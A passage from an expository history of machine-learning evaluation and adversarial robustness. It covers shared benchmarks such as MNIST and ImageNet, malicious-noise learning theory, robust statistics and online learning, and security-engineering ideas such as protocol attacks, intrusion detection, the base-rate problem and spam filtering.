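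Highleyman's 1961 dissertation included the first formal study of such splits and proposed empirical risk minimisation for pattern classification. Average error was therefore an objective before the field had any competitions, so competitions can't be the reason researchers first chose it. Highleyman left pattern recognition by 1963. Fewer than 20 copies of his data may ever have existed, and hardly anyone remembered the data by the time shared test sets became common in the late 1980s.

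Shared tests returned largely because funders distrusted researchers. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American work on machine translation, judged it prone to "glamor and deceit", and brought its funding close to zero for decades. By the mid-1980s many funders doubted AI in general. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, responded by having NIST prepare shared speech data and by judging his programme on its scores. *Datasets*, a history of the main collections, cites the computational linguist Kenneth Church as saying that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

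Donoho calls this arrangement the common task framework, a name he takes from the linguist Mark Liberman. Competitors all get the same public training data and submit prediction rules to a referee, who runs them on hidden test data and announces the scores. Donoho believes the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used the framework systematically. He also says it leads to "a total focus on optimization of empirical performance".

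DARPA's organisers hid the test data to stop dishonest researchers from fitting their rules to the answers. They did not defend against dishonest inputs, because the people whose speech and writing made up the data had no part in the contest.

As the practice spread, the test data became even more like the training data. NIST had released a set of handwritten digits in which the training examples came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and the test examples from 500 high school students. When Burges, Cortes and LeCun turned these into MNIST in 1998, they mixed digits from the two groups before splitting them into new training and test sets. A test on MNIST therefore comes much closer to meeting the i.i.d. assumption, but it no longer shows how well a model trained only on the employees' digits recognises the students'. Servedio notes that this kind of train-and-test practice corresponds to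 the PAC model's use of one distribution for both learning and assessment.

MNIST scores also gave no credit for resisting deliberate alterations. The common version has 10,000 test images, and in February 1999 the best method listed on LeCun's website had an error of 0.7%. Suppose its designers had protected it from deliberately altered images, but in doing so had raised its ordinary error to 1.7%. The method would have dropped from first place to behind eleven others.

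ImageNet greatly increased the rewards for reducing average error. Its annual competition ran from 2010 to 2017 and used about a million photographs in 1,000 classes for its best-known task. In 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won by a wide margin, which helped to start the present era of deep learning. Such contests are the best argument for average accuracy as a goal, because they let researchers tell which ideas worked, and the steady gains carried over into products such as phones that recognise speech.

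Those scores also depend on a benign environment in a second way, because the guarantee for 1,000 models holds only if nobody designs a model after seeing how earlier ones scored. Hardt and Recht describe how someone could violate this condition and get a misleading score. The person submits 1,000 programs that label inputs "yes" or "no" at random, keeps the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and then submits a program that follows the majority vote of those 500. On a test set of 10,000 examples, this last program will be right about 57% of the time, but on fresh data it will be right only about 50% of the time. Its test score is therefore about seven percentage points too high, compared with the 2.3 points the guarantee allowed.

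Real researchers also try again after seeing their scores, and the textbook authors Duda and Hart had already warned against "training on the testing data" in 1973. Some contest organisers guarded against this. Netflix received 44,014 submissions to its contest to predict film ratings, which ran from 2006 to 2009. It used half of its hidden ratings for the public ranking and the other half to decide the winner.

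When researchers later built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by the original procedures, every model they tried did substantially worse than on the old ones. But models that had done better on the old sets also tended to do better on the new ones, so years of reuse had not ruined the comparisons between models. Hardt and Recht give two partial explanations: most models make similar predictions, and researchers tend to publish only clear improvements. Nobody in the field was submitting random programs to game the test scores. The loss of accuracy is still a warning, because it happened without any attacker and with data from almost the same source.

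To score models on attacked inputs instead, a referee would have to attack each submission separately. A fixed file of test examples would not be enough, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. Scoring would therefore take more work than the framework required, and results would be harder to compare.

### The verdict of 2018

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) wrote in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that machine learning had traditionally assumed a benign environment in both training and evaluation. They said this assumption was useful for designing effective algorithms, but implicitly ruled out an adversary who changes the distribution at either stage. Their examples include a malware author who alters a program's code to get it past a detector. They doubted that the testing practices of the time could ever give defenders a lasting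 advantage, so they wanted researchers to build more tools that verify models.

The first half of the verdict is hard to dispute after the successes of MNIST and ImageNet. The word "implicitly" fits those later benchmarks better than the early work. DARPA's 1971 specification explicitly asked for cooperative speakers, so its readers knew that the error target did not apply to uncooperative ones. Readers can't tell from a single accuracy figure on a held-out test set which conditions it excludes. The verdict also describes practice better than theory, since Kearns and Li had studied learning from maliciously corrupted examples long before 2018.

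## Adversaries in learning theory before 2004

Theorists began proving results about learning against an adversary within a year of Valiant's PAC paper, and statisticians had been studying badly corrupted data since about 1960. By the early 1990s there were theorems about learning from examples that an adversary supplies, estimating averages when some readings are false, and predicting sequences that an opponent chooses one step at a time. None of this work produced a spam filter that spammers couldn't beat. One explanation is that theorists used the adversary only to represent their ignorance about errors, and had no real opponent in mind. To judge this explanation, we need to look at what the adversary can do in each theorem and how the learner is scored.

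### Malicious noise

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, extended his model to training data in which some examples are wrong in unpredictable ways. Kearns and Li analyzed this extension in a 1988 conference paper and a fuller 1993 version. Each time the learner requests an example, it gets a clean one from the usual distribution with probability 1 − η. With probability η, the noise rate, an adversary supplies any input with any label. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and it has unlimited computing power. But it cannot remove clean examples or tamper with the final assessment, which measures the hypothesis on the usual distribution.

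There is a limit to the noise that any learner can tolerate. Suppose that only two rules are possible and that they disagree on a single rare input, which has probability e. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it sends this input with the wrong label. True labels for the input then arrive at rate (1 − η)e and false ones at rate η. When the two rates are equal, the data look the same whichever rule is true:

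(1 − η)e = η, so η = e / (1 + e)

With e at 0.1, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. In 1,100 training examples, we would expect 100 from the adversary and 1,000 honest ones, of which 100 show the rare input. The learner sees the rare input with each label about 100 times and has to guess. A wrong guess gives an error of 10%, and Kearns and Li require an error strictly below e. More data would not help, because true and false labels grow at the same rate. If the noise rate is above the limit, the adversary can simply give honest answers part of the time. (Kearns and Li's own proof is a little longer because their learner asks for positive and negative examples separately.)

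A learner that tosses a coin whenever it meets the disputed input is wrong there only half the time, which raises the limit to 2e/(1 + 2e), or 16.7% in the example.

Random errors are much easier to handle than malicious ones. If every label has the same 40% chance of being wrong, the true label is still the more common one for each input, and for some concept classes efficient algorithms can tolerate any error rate below 50%. The malicious adversary does more damage because it concentrates all its errors on one input.

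A single mislabeled example can ruin the elimination algorithm for conjunctions, which removes every requirement that a positive example violates. If an adversary sends an input that violates all the requirements of the true rule and labels it positive, the algorithm removes them all. Once correctly labeled examples have removed the unnecessary requirements, no requirements remain, and the hypothesis labels every input positive. At a noise rate of 0.01%, a sample of 11,450 examples has a 68% chance of including at least one from the adversary.

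A more careful algorithm can tolerate more noise than this, but Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can tolerate much if it learns from positive examples alone. For conjunctions over 100 variables, with e at 10%, any such algorithm fails at a noise rate of about 0.1%. Negative examples help because the learner can compare them with the positive ones.

A learner with unlimited computing time can choose the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Kearns and Li showed that for a finite class and a large enough sample, this hypothesis has error below e with high probability if the noise rate is below e/4. The true rule disagrees with at most about e/4 of the sample, while any hypothesis with error e or more disagrees with at least about 3e/4. But finding the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements may require trying all 3^100 conjunctions over 100 Boolean variables.

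They also found a general trick that takes less computation. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm many times on separate small samples, hoping that one sample contains no false examples. If the algorithm needs 1,000 examples and the noise rate is 0.69%, about one run in 1,000 will be clean. Five thousand runs will almost certainly include a clean one, and testing all the hypotheses on further examples will identify a good one, as long as the noise rate is also well below e. But the tolerable noise rate falls as the required sample grows.

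For conjunctions, tolerating close to the maximum noise may be infeasible. Each requirement in a conjunction rules out some negative examples, but false data may make it appear to rule out positive ones as well. The learner must find requirements that together rule out all the negative examples while appearing to rule out few positive ones. This is the set cover problem, and no efficient method is known that always finds the best collection. Kearns and Li proved that an efficient learner that returns a conjunction and tolerates close to the maximum noise would also solve set cover much more accurately than the best method of the time.

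### Nasty noise

The malicious adversary cannot choose which honest examples the learner loses. Kearns and Li mentioned a stronger adversary that may change a fixed share of the finished sample, and thought it realistic because faulty transmission equipment can produce bursts of errors. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) defined a similar adversary that sees the whole honest sample, then replaces the examples it chooses with its own. The number replaced varies by chance but averages a share η of the sample.

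This adversary can force about twice the error. Suppose the two rules disagree on an input with probability 2η. The adversary reverses the label on half of the training examples with this input, so the learner again sees both labels equally often. At a noise rate of 9.1%, a sample of 1,100 contains about 200 examples of the disputed input, and the adversary relabels 100. If the learner guesses wrong, its error is now 18.2% instead of 10%. Bshouty and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class, but that with enough examples and computing time, the error can be brought arbitrarily close to 2η for any class of finite VC dimension.

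No one made a general comparison of the two adversaries for efficient algorithms until November 2025. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) give different answers for algorithms that must work on every distribution and those that need to work on only one.

When an algorithm must work on every distribution, the nasty adversary is essentially no harder than the malicious one. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class at some rate of malicious noise, an efficient algorithm can also learn it at the same rate of nasty noise. The main idea is that removing honest examples amounts to changing their distribution, and the algorithm already works on every distribution. The informal version of the theorem says that the error grows by only 1%. This is hard to reconcile with the limits of 10% and 18.2% at the same noise rate, so it is safer to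 read the result as a statement about which classes remain efficiently learnable than about the exact error.

When the algorithm has to work on only one known distribution, the rates of malicious and nasty noise it can tolerate can differ by any factor, assuming that standard secure cryptography exists. Blanc and colleagues prove this with an artificial class of rules. Some inputs reveal the bits of a coded key, and the labels of the others look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can add a false value for a bit, but the honest value is still in the data. The learner detects the contradiction, treats the bit as missing and uses the code to recover it. A nasty adversary replaces the honest value, which leaves no contradiction. Because the codewords contain few 1s, it can change them all to 0s within its allowed rate, and the learner receives only zeros whatever the key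 was.

The gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, so that adding the same input once with each label does not change their output. Blanc and colleagues can convert any such algorithm into one that tolerates nasty noise at just under half the malicious rate. The rate halves because a malicious adversary needs two examples to imitate one nasty replacement, one to cancel the honest example and one to add the false one. It is not known whether the larger gap ever arises for a natural class of rules. The gap matters for security because someone who can edit a stored data set is closer to the nasty adversary, while someone who can only add to it is closer to the malicious one.

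### Robust statistics

Statisticians found the same problem in ordinary measurements. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports of gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points, copying mistakes and readings from the wrong population. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12% gross errors. In one set of seismogram readings, 5% were certainly wrong and another 2% were suspect. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values were "the rule rather than the exception".

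Stigler (2010) credits John Tukey and Peter Huber with founding the study of robust methods, which are methods that still work when their assumptions are slightly wrong. Their contamination model says that the data come from the mixture

(1 − η) × G + η × H

where G is the distribution the statistician assumed, usually a normal one, and H is a source of bad values. Tukey's examples in 1960 used an H with the same centre as G and three times the spread. In 1964 Huber left H unknown and looked for the estimate whose worst performance over the possible choices of H was best. This is Wald's minimax criterion again, but here the adversary controls only a share η of the data, so the answer is much less pessimistic. Huber's estimate treats readings near the centre as the mean does and puts a limit on how far any distant reading can pull it.

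Tukey showed that even mild contamination can change which measure of spread is more efficient. For perfectly normal data, the standard deviation is more efficient than the mean deviation, the average distance from the centre. Hampel reports that 0.18% contamination is enough to reverse this order, and he attributes the value to a correction by Huber. Stigler gives Tukey's figure as 0.8%, but a direct calculation supports the lower number.

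The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose we weigh a parcel seven times and get 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103 grams. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 100. If a clerk types 1,000 instead of 100, the mean rises to about 229 but the median only to 101. An opponent who replaces three readings can raise the median to 103 at most, because four original readings remain, but one who replaces four can set it to any value. For large samples, the median's breakdown point is therefore 50%, while the mean's is practically zero because corrupting one reading is enough. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the readings at each end before averaging, has a breakdown point of about that share.

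The median resists contamination, but on clean, normal data it needs about 57% more readings than the mean for the same precision. Trimmed means are a good compromise. In Tukey's examples, with up to 10% contamination, Hampel puts the efficiency of a 6% trimmed mean above about 95% throughout, while that of the ordinary mean falls to about 70%.

Computation becomes a serious obstacle when each data point consists of many numbers, or coordinates. If we take the median of each coordinate separately, small errors add up. With 10% contamination, an adversary can shift the median of normal data by about 0.14 standard deviations. Doing this in each of 10,000 independent coordinates produces a combined error of 14 standard deviations. Statisticians knew of estimates that avoid this growth, but the methods for computing them took time exponential in the number of coordinates.

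In 2016 two groups of computer scientists found efficient methods for such data. A group of bad points cannot move the mean far without noticeably raising the variance. If 10% of the points are bad, they have to lie about ten standard deviations away in some direction to shift the mean by one standard deviation, and this raises the variance in that direction from 1 to nearly 10. An algorithm can therefore find the direction with the highest variance, remove points that lie far out along it, and repeat until no direction has unusually high variance. It needs some knowledge of how much clean data vary.

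All these methods try to recover a property of G, the clean part of the data. Hampel says that interest is in "the bulk of the data" and warns that robust methods may be unsuitable for quantities such as incomes, where extreme values are real and affect the average we want. Fraud detection has a similar problem, because a method that discards unusual records may discard the frauds.

### Sequences chosen by an opponent

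Online learning gives the adversary control over every example. In Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model of 1988, the learner sees an input, predicts its label, and is then told the correct label before the next input arrives. The model does not assume that inputs are drawn from a probability distribution. The learner aims to limit its total number of mistakes on any sequence of inputs, however long, provided that some rule in a known class labels every input correctly.

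The simplest method is the halving algorithm, which predicts by majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Suppose a filter has eight possible rules of the form "spam if the message has at least k links", with k from 1 to 8, and answers "spam" when the vote is tied. An opponent sends a message with four links. Rules 1 to 4 vote "spam" and rules 5 to 8 vote "not spam", so the filter answers "spam". The opponent says this is wrong, which eliminates rules 1 to 4. He then sends messages with six and seven links and again says that neither is spam. Only rule 8 is left, so the filter can make no more mistakes.

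Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so N rules allow at most log₂N mistakes, or three in this example. For conjunctions over 100 variables, the bound is 158 mistakes on a sequence of any length. But the algorithm must count the votes of up to 5 × 10^47 rules before each answer, so nobody can run it. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm avoids this count for rules of the form "x₃ or x₁₇ or x₆₀" by keeping one weight per variable. If only k of n variables matter, its mistake bound grows with k log n.

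The adversary is also useful for comparing algorithms. *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* (Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, 1997) describes an opponent's strategy that forces the Perceptron to make a number of mistakes proportional to kN on the same kind of rule. With 10,000 variables, this is a very large disadvantage compared with Winnow. The opponent is only a device in the proof for showing how badly the Perceptron can do.

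The halving algorithm fails if no rule is perfect, because it eventually eliminates all of them. The weighted majority algorithm, by Littlestone and Warmuth, keeps every rule but halves its weight whenever it is wrong. If the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the update removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total is at most N × (3/4)^M. A rule that has made m mistakes still has weight (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total, and therefore

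M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂N)

With eight rules, the best of which is wrong 10 times, the algorithm makes at most 31 mistakes.

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues) gives a sharper result by letting the algorithm predict with probabilities. Its experts forecast rain each morning, and nature then decides the weather without any restriction. No forecaster can beat random guessing on every possible sequence, so the paper calls a naive worst-case analysis "fruitless". It measures regret instead, the learner's expected number of mistakes minus that of the best expert in hindsight. Over T rounds with N experts, regret need not exceed about

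√(T × ln N / 2)

apart from a small extra term. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107 mistakes, or roughly one per 100 predictions.

Finding the exact optimal prediction is intractable in general because it requires averaging over all possible future sequences. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm that updates only one weight per expert in each round, so it is practical for a modest number of experts.

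An algorithm with low regret can still have a high error rate. If spammers find messages that each of the ten filters in a collection misjudges 40% of the time, the guarantee allows an error of about 41%. The comparison with the best filter is also questionable when spammers react, because it uses mail they wrote to beat the combined system. If the company had used only that filter, they would have written different mail.

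### Ignorance or an opponent

The researchers' stated motives support the view that the adversary represented ignorance of how errors and data arise. Kearns and Li mentioned an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment and hardware errors, and they chose a worst-case model because they saw no justification for assuming that such errors follow a convenient pattern. Hampel attributed bad readings to blunders, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues wanted to assume as little as possible about how the data arise.

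The definitions allow a stronger adversary than these motives require. Kearns and Li describe an adversary "whose goal is to foil the learning algorithm" and give it access to the learner's internal state, which an equipment fault would not have. Bshouty and colleagues let theirs use its knowledge of the learning algorithm. A theorem that covers every possible corruption also covers deliberate ones, whatever motivated it. Its guarantee therefore applies to a real attacker who controls less than the tolerated share of the training examples, provided the other assumptions hold.

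The malicious-noise guarantee may not protect what the adversary is attacking. Suppose a spammer has written an advertisement that never occurs in the clean distribution, and he inserts training examples that label it "not spam". Kearns and Li expressly allow their adversary to send such inputs. A filter that learns to pass this advertisement but judges everything else correctly has zero error on the clean distribution, so it is a perfect result under the theorem even though the spammer got what he wanted. The model also leaves out evasion, because the adversary acts only during training.

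Ignorance of real attackers helps explain how learning theory scored models, more than it explains the powers it gave the adversary. An engineer whose training data is corrupted by a faulty cable wants to know whether the trained model will still work on normal data, and average error on the clean distribution measures this. A researcher who began with spam would have had to consider what the spammer wanted to send.

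## How security engineering treats failure

Computer security engineers first decide whom a system has to withstand. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) advises them to do this before designing any defence, because otherwise they may defend the system against the wrong adversary. His list of possible adversaries ranges from people who blunder into a system by accident to disgruntled employees, organised crime and nation-states. A deliberate attacker looks for the conditions under which a system fails, so the system's record in ordinary use is a poor guide to how well it will withstand an attack.

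### Murphy's computer and Satan's

*Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) gives the best-known description of this difference. Anderson and Needham write that most engineers assume a computer that is more or less good and a program that is probably fairly bad. Failures are accidental, as in Murphy's law. On "Satan's computer", an opponent controls the network, and the computer's answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Bruce Schneier's foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2001) adds that the opponent makes things fail "again and again", as Goodfellow's test set attack does to a classifier.

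Anderson and Needham's examples are cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of messages by which two parties prove who they are. One that Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978 uses public-key encryption, which lets anyone lock a message so that only one person can open it. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, locked for Bob. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, locked for Alice. Alice returns Bob's number, locked for Bob. Each has now opened a message that nobody else could open, so each should be sure of the other's identity.

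In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Bob thinks it came directly from Alice and replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read this reply, but he forwards it to Alice, who thinks Charlie wrote it. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Charlie, who passes it to Bob. Bob is now convinced that Charlie is Alice. Similarly, a weak player can beat or draw with a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other.

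Alice and Bob followed the rules during this attack, and the encryption worked. Random errors on the network would practically never produce the right sequence of messages, so years of normal use would not reveal the flaw. It took 17 years to find, even though the protocol has only three messages, and a flaw in another well-known protocol took 12 years. Putting the names of both parties in the messages prevents Lowe's attack, because Alice can then see that the reply came from Bob.

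### Independent faults and repeated attacks

Engineers protect systems from accidents by duplicating the parts that may fail. Suppose three computers run the same program, and a majority vote decides which answer to use. If each computer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. This calculation multiplies probabilities, so it assumes independence, as the second line of the PAC proof did. That is reasonable when parts wear out in separate machines. But an attacker who finds a message that makes the program fail can send it to all three computers, and all three will fail.

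Schneider argues against relying on Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods that keep a system's output correct as long as the number of parts behaving maliciously stays below a limit. An attack that succeeds on one copy will probably succeed on the others, so it can exceed that limit. Extra copies also make secrets harder to keep. If three computers store a password and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 3%.

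Designers can try to make the copies different, for example by having separate teams write the programs. Schneider reports some evidence that diverse mechanisms share fewer vulnerabilities, but he points out that nobody has a concrete definition of diversity. An attacker could exploit any similarity between the copies.

### Open design

In an 1883 treatise on military ciphers, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. He wanted a cipher to remain secure even if the enemy captured the entire system, as long as the key stayed secret. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing an encryption system may take years.

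Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same idea to computers in their tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under the heading "open design", they say that protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on the attacker's ignorance. Outsiders can then review the design without weakening the protection. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces the tutorial's main page of design principles for a security course.

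A footnote in the tutorial gives the case for secrecy. Some people, especially those used to military security, accepted that a system should be safe even if its design leaked, but still wanted to hide the design because an attacker who has to work it out by experiment needs more resources and is more likely to be detected. Schneider finds questionable assumptions on both sides, since secrecy helps only where people can keep secrets, and publication helps only if reviewers look for flaws and report them. In 2007 he saw no hard evidence that open-source software had fewer vulnerabilities. Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Microsoft typically saw attacks rise sharply just after it issued one, apparently because attackers studied the repair to find the flaw.

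A trained classifier fits Kerckhoffs's scheme badly because it has no short key that its owner can replace after a leak. If a spammer gets a copy of a filter, its owner has to train a different one. The new filter may repeat many of the old one's mistakes, since models trained for the same task tend to make similar predictions. Researchers who test defences for machine learning now usually assume, as Kerckhoffs did, that the attacker knows the defence.

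### Work factor

When a system depends on a secret key, engineers can often calculate the work factor, which is the amount of work an attacker needs to find the key. A password of four random letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who types one guess every ten seconds needs up to 53 days to try them all, but a program that makes 1,000 guesses a second needs less than eight minutes. Each extra letter adds one keystroke for the user and multiplies the attacker's work by 26, so the same program needs up to 6.6 years to try every eight-letter password.

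Making a classifier more accurate increases its owner's work about as much as an attacker's. Cutting a spam filter's error rate to a tenth makes a spammer search about ten times as long for a mistake, but by the PAC formula, the filter also needs about ten times as many training examples.

Even for passwords, the calculation covers only guessing attacks. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, Saltzer and Schroeder listed work factor as an idea from physical security that applies "imperfectly" to computers. Nobody can calculate how long it will take to discover an unknown mistake in a program, and an attacker who finds one may not need the password.

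### The weakest point

Suppose a house has five outside doors. Four have locks that take a burglar an hour to pick, and the fifth has a lock that takes two minutes. The average is about 48 minutes, but the burglar can get in through the fifth door in two. If the owner doubles the time it takes to pick the four good locks, the average rises to about 96 minutes, but the burglar can still get in through the fifth door just as quickly.

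Anderson's surveys of banks and utility meters found that the great majority of real security failures came from blunders in design or management. Attackers rarely tried to break the encryption. Anderson and Needham describe one such blunder in a prepayment electricity meter. Customers bought tokens that transferred units of electricity to a meter at home. The designers protected the value on each token but forgot to protect the code for the price per unit, so anyone who changed the price to a fraction of a cent could keep a meter running almost forever.

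Ordinary testing tends to miss such blunders. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access, so nobody notices when an improper route is open. Their principle of "fail-safe defaults" makes some mistakes easier to notice. The system refuses every request unless a rule permits it, so a forgotten rule locks out a legitimate user, who reports the problem. If the system instead allowed everything that no rule forbade, a forgotten rule would let in an intruder, who has no reason to report it.

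A second defence behind the first can make up for a weak point. If the burglar had to pass through all five doors one after another, he would need just over four hours. Schneider gives the example of a cash machine that asks for both a card and a PIN. Someone who steals the card will probably not know the PIN. But both checks depend on the same customer, so a robber who kidnaps the customer can get both.

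### Intrusion detection

Some attackers will get past any set of defences, so operators also want to know when one does. An intrusion detector searches the records of a computer or network for signs of an attack. One type looks for signatures, which are patterns from earlier attacks, and has difficulty detecting new attacks. Another type, the anomaly detector, learns what normal activity looks like and reports anything else.

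Dorothy Denning set out the general model for anomaly detection in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). A program keeps a statistical profile of each user, compares every new record with the profile, reports large deviations and updates the profile as habits change. One of her tests raises an alarm when a measurement is more than d standard deviations from the user's average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of normal measurements lie that far from the average, whatever their distribution, so the limit is 6.25% when d is 4.

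Suppose an employee opens 50 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the detector raises an alarm above 90. The inequality limits false alarms if the employee's future behaviour has the same distribution as before, but it doesn't limit missed intrusions. A thief with the employee's password can copy 85 files a day without an alarm. He can also increase the number slowly, so that the detector updates its profile and classifies the theft as normal. Researchers at Berkeley later included this kind of attack on the training data in a general taxonomy.

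DARPA extended its system of shared tests to intrusion detection in 1998 and 1999, through evaluations run by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a simulated network with artificial traffic modelled on a large air force base and a research institute. The organisers inserted attacks into this traffic and tested whether several signature-based detectors could find them. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen before, but false alarms did not increase.

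Axelsson suspected that the false-alarm figures were too favourable. The organisers had changed the attacks between training and testing, but apparently not the background traffic, so the evaluation did not test how the detectors would react to unfamiliar but harmless activity. He could not check this because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data. If he was right, the evaluation tested detection on new attacks but still measured false alarms under something close to the i.i.d. assumption.

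### The base-rate problem

Even a detector that catches every attack can be useless if attacks are rare. Axelsson imagines a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so 20 records should raise an alarm. If the detector flags all 20 but also flags 0.1% of the harmless records, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

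In general, if p is the share of records that come from intrusions, d the share of these that the detector flags, and a the share of harmless records that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

Because p is tiny, the result depends mostly on a. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.001%, there are about ten false alarms, and two-thirds of alarms are real. If the detector also misses 30% of the intrusive records, that share drops only to 58%. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that people lose faith in an alarm that is wrong even half the time. He found that several published detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times the rate he thought necessary.

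Average error does not reveal this problem. Like the fraud rule that always returned "no", a detector that never raises an alarm is wrong on only 20 records in a million, compared with about 1,000 for the detector that catches every intrusion.

The problem has persisted. Siva Kumar (2015), in *Suppressing false alerts in data security*, describes on-call engineers who receive far too many false alerts, and traces the excess to the same arithmetic. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wants researchers to analyse false alarms as closely as correct ones.

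### Mimicry

Some of the best results in Axelsson's comparison came from detectors that monitored system calls, a program's requests to the operating system. They learned which short sequences of calls a program makes in normal use and raised an alarm at unfamiliar ones. At some settings their false-alarm rates were close to zero, and one result almost met Axelsson's requirement.

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker who knew how a detector of this type worked could disguise a real intrusion so that every sequence of calls looked like the normal behaviour the detector had learned. Its detection rate on earlier attacks had measured how well it caught intruders who were not trying to avoid it.

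This problem is separate from the base rate. More accurate statistics on normal behaviour would reduce false alarms, but they would not stop an intruder whose behaviour falls within the normal range. A stricter definition of normal would leave him less room but would cause more false alarms.

### Detectors in papers and in use

By 2010 researchers had published a great deal on anomaly detection, but few operators used it. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) call this "a striking gap" and explain it by arguing that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds.

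An anomaly detector is trained mostly on normal traffic and must recognise everything else as suspicious, whereas a program that reads handwriting is trained on examples of every letter. Normal traffic is so varied that harmless oddities are common. When the detector reports one, the operator usually cannot learn from the report what it means, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Realistic test data are hard to get, so a good score in a paper may be a poor guide to performance on a real network.

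The adversary is only one of the difficulties the paper lists, and the others would remain even if no intruder ever adapted to a detector. Mimicry alone therefore does not explain why operators avoided these systems. Stanford lecture slides that cite the paper recommend narrowing the task and classifying known types instead of searching for anything unusual. They also suggest using machine learning to discover which features matter, then building an ordinary, non-learning detector from those features.

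### Budgets and probabilities

Security engineers rarely try to rule out every possible failure. Schneider stresses that an attacker needs only one exploitable vulnerability, while the defender must worry about all of them. But he also says that a system can be secure even if the defender does not find or repair every vulnerability, because the attackers it faces are unable to exploit some of them.

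He recommends that defenders calculate expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a shop has a 2% chance each year of losing $50,000 of jewellery to burglars, its expected loss is $1,000 a year. A lock that halves the probability is worth buying if it costs less than $500 a year, counting the nuisance of carrying another key. The owner can also buy insurance or install cameras. Banks know that a thief can eventually open a vault, so they rely on cameras and the police to make robbery unattractive.

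Deciding when to act on alarms involves a similar trade-off. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper therefore analyses policies that set how long the operator waits before responding.

Expected loss is an average, so the two traditions are closer than the contrast between Murphy and Satan suggests. But in the night watchman example, the chance of a burglary depends on what the owner does. Schneider admits that defenders can seldom estimate such probabilities precisely, but thinks even rough figures help them avoid paying for far more security than they need.

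Past losses can be a misleading basis for those figures. Schneider notes that an attack may take great skill to design but almost none to repeat once somebody has put a program for it on the web. Anyone who can download a file may then be able to exploit a vulnerability that only a few experts could exploit last month, and the defender's records won't show the change until the attacks begin.

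## Spam filters and attacks on a trained classifier

Machine learning researchers received spam themselves, but Fawcett complained in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that they usually treated filtering as a static text classification problem. Spam changed partly with fashion, as when advertisements for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards flooded inboxes in April 2003, and partly because spammers rewrote their messages to get past filters. Methods for tracking drifting data can adapt to changes in fashion, but they do not account for changes that depend on the filter itself. Two papers, in 2004 and 2005, formulated such changes as a mathematical problem. One assumed a spammer who knows the filter completely, and the other a spammer who can only send it test messages.

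### How a filter adds up words

Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) reported that a filter which combined the spam probabilities of individual words missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) found that most filters of this type had levelled off at 99.9% accuracy. Both figures are averages over mail that people had already received.

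The standard method was naive Bayes. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it "naively" assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of each other. The filter can then multiply the probabilities of the separate words, or add their logarithms:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

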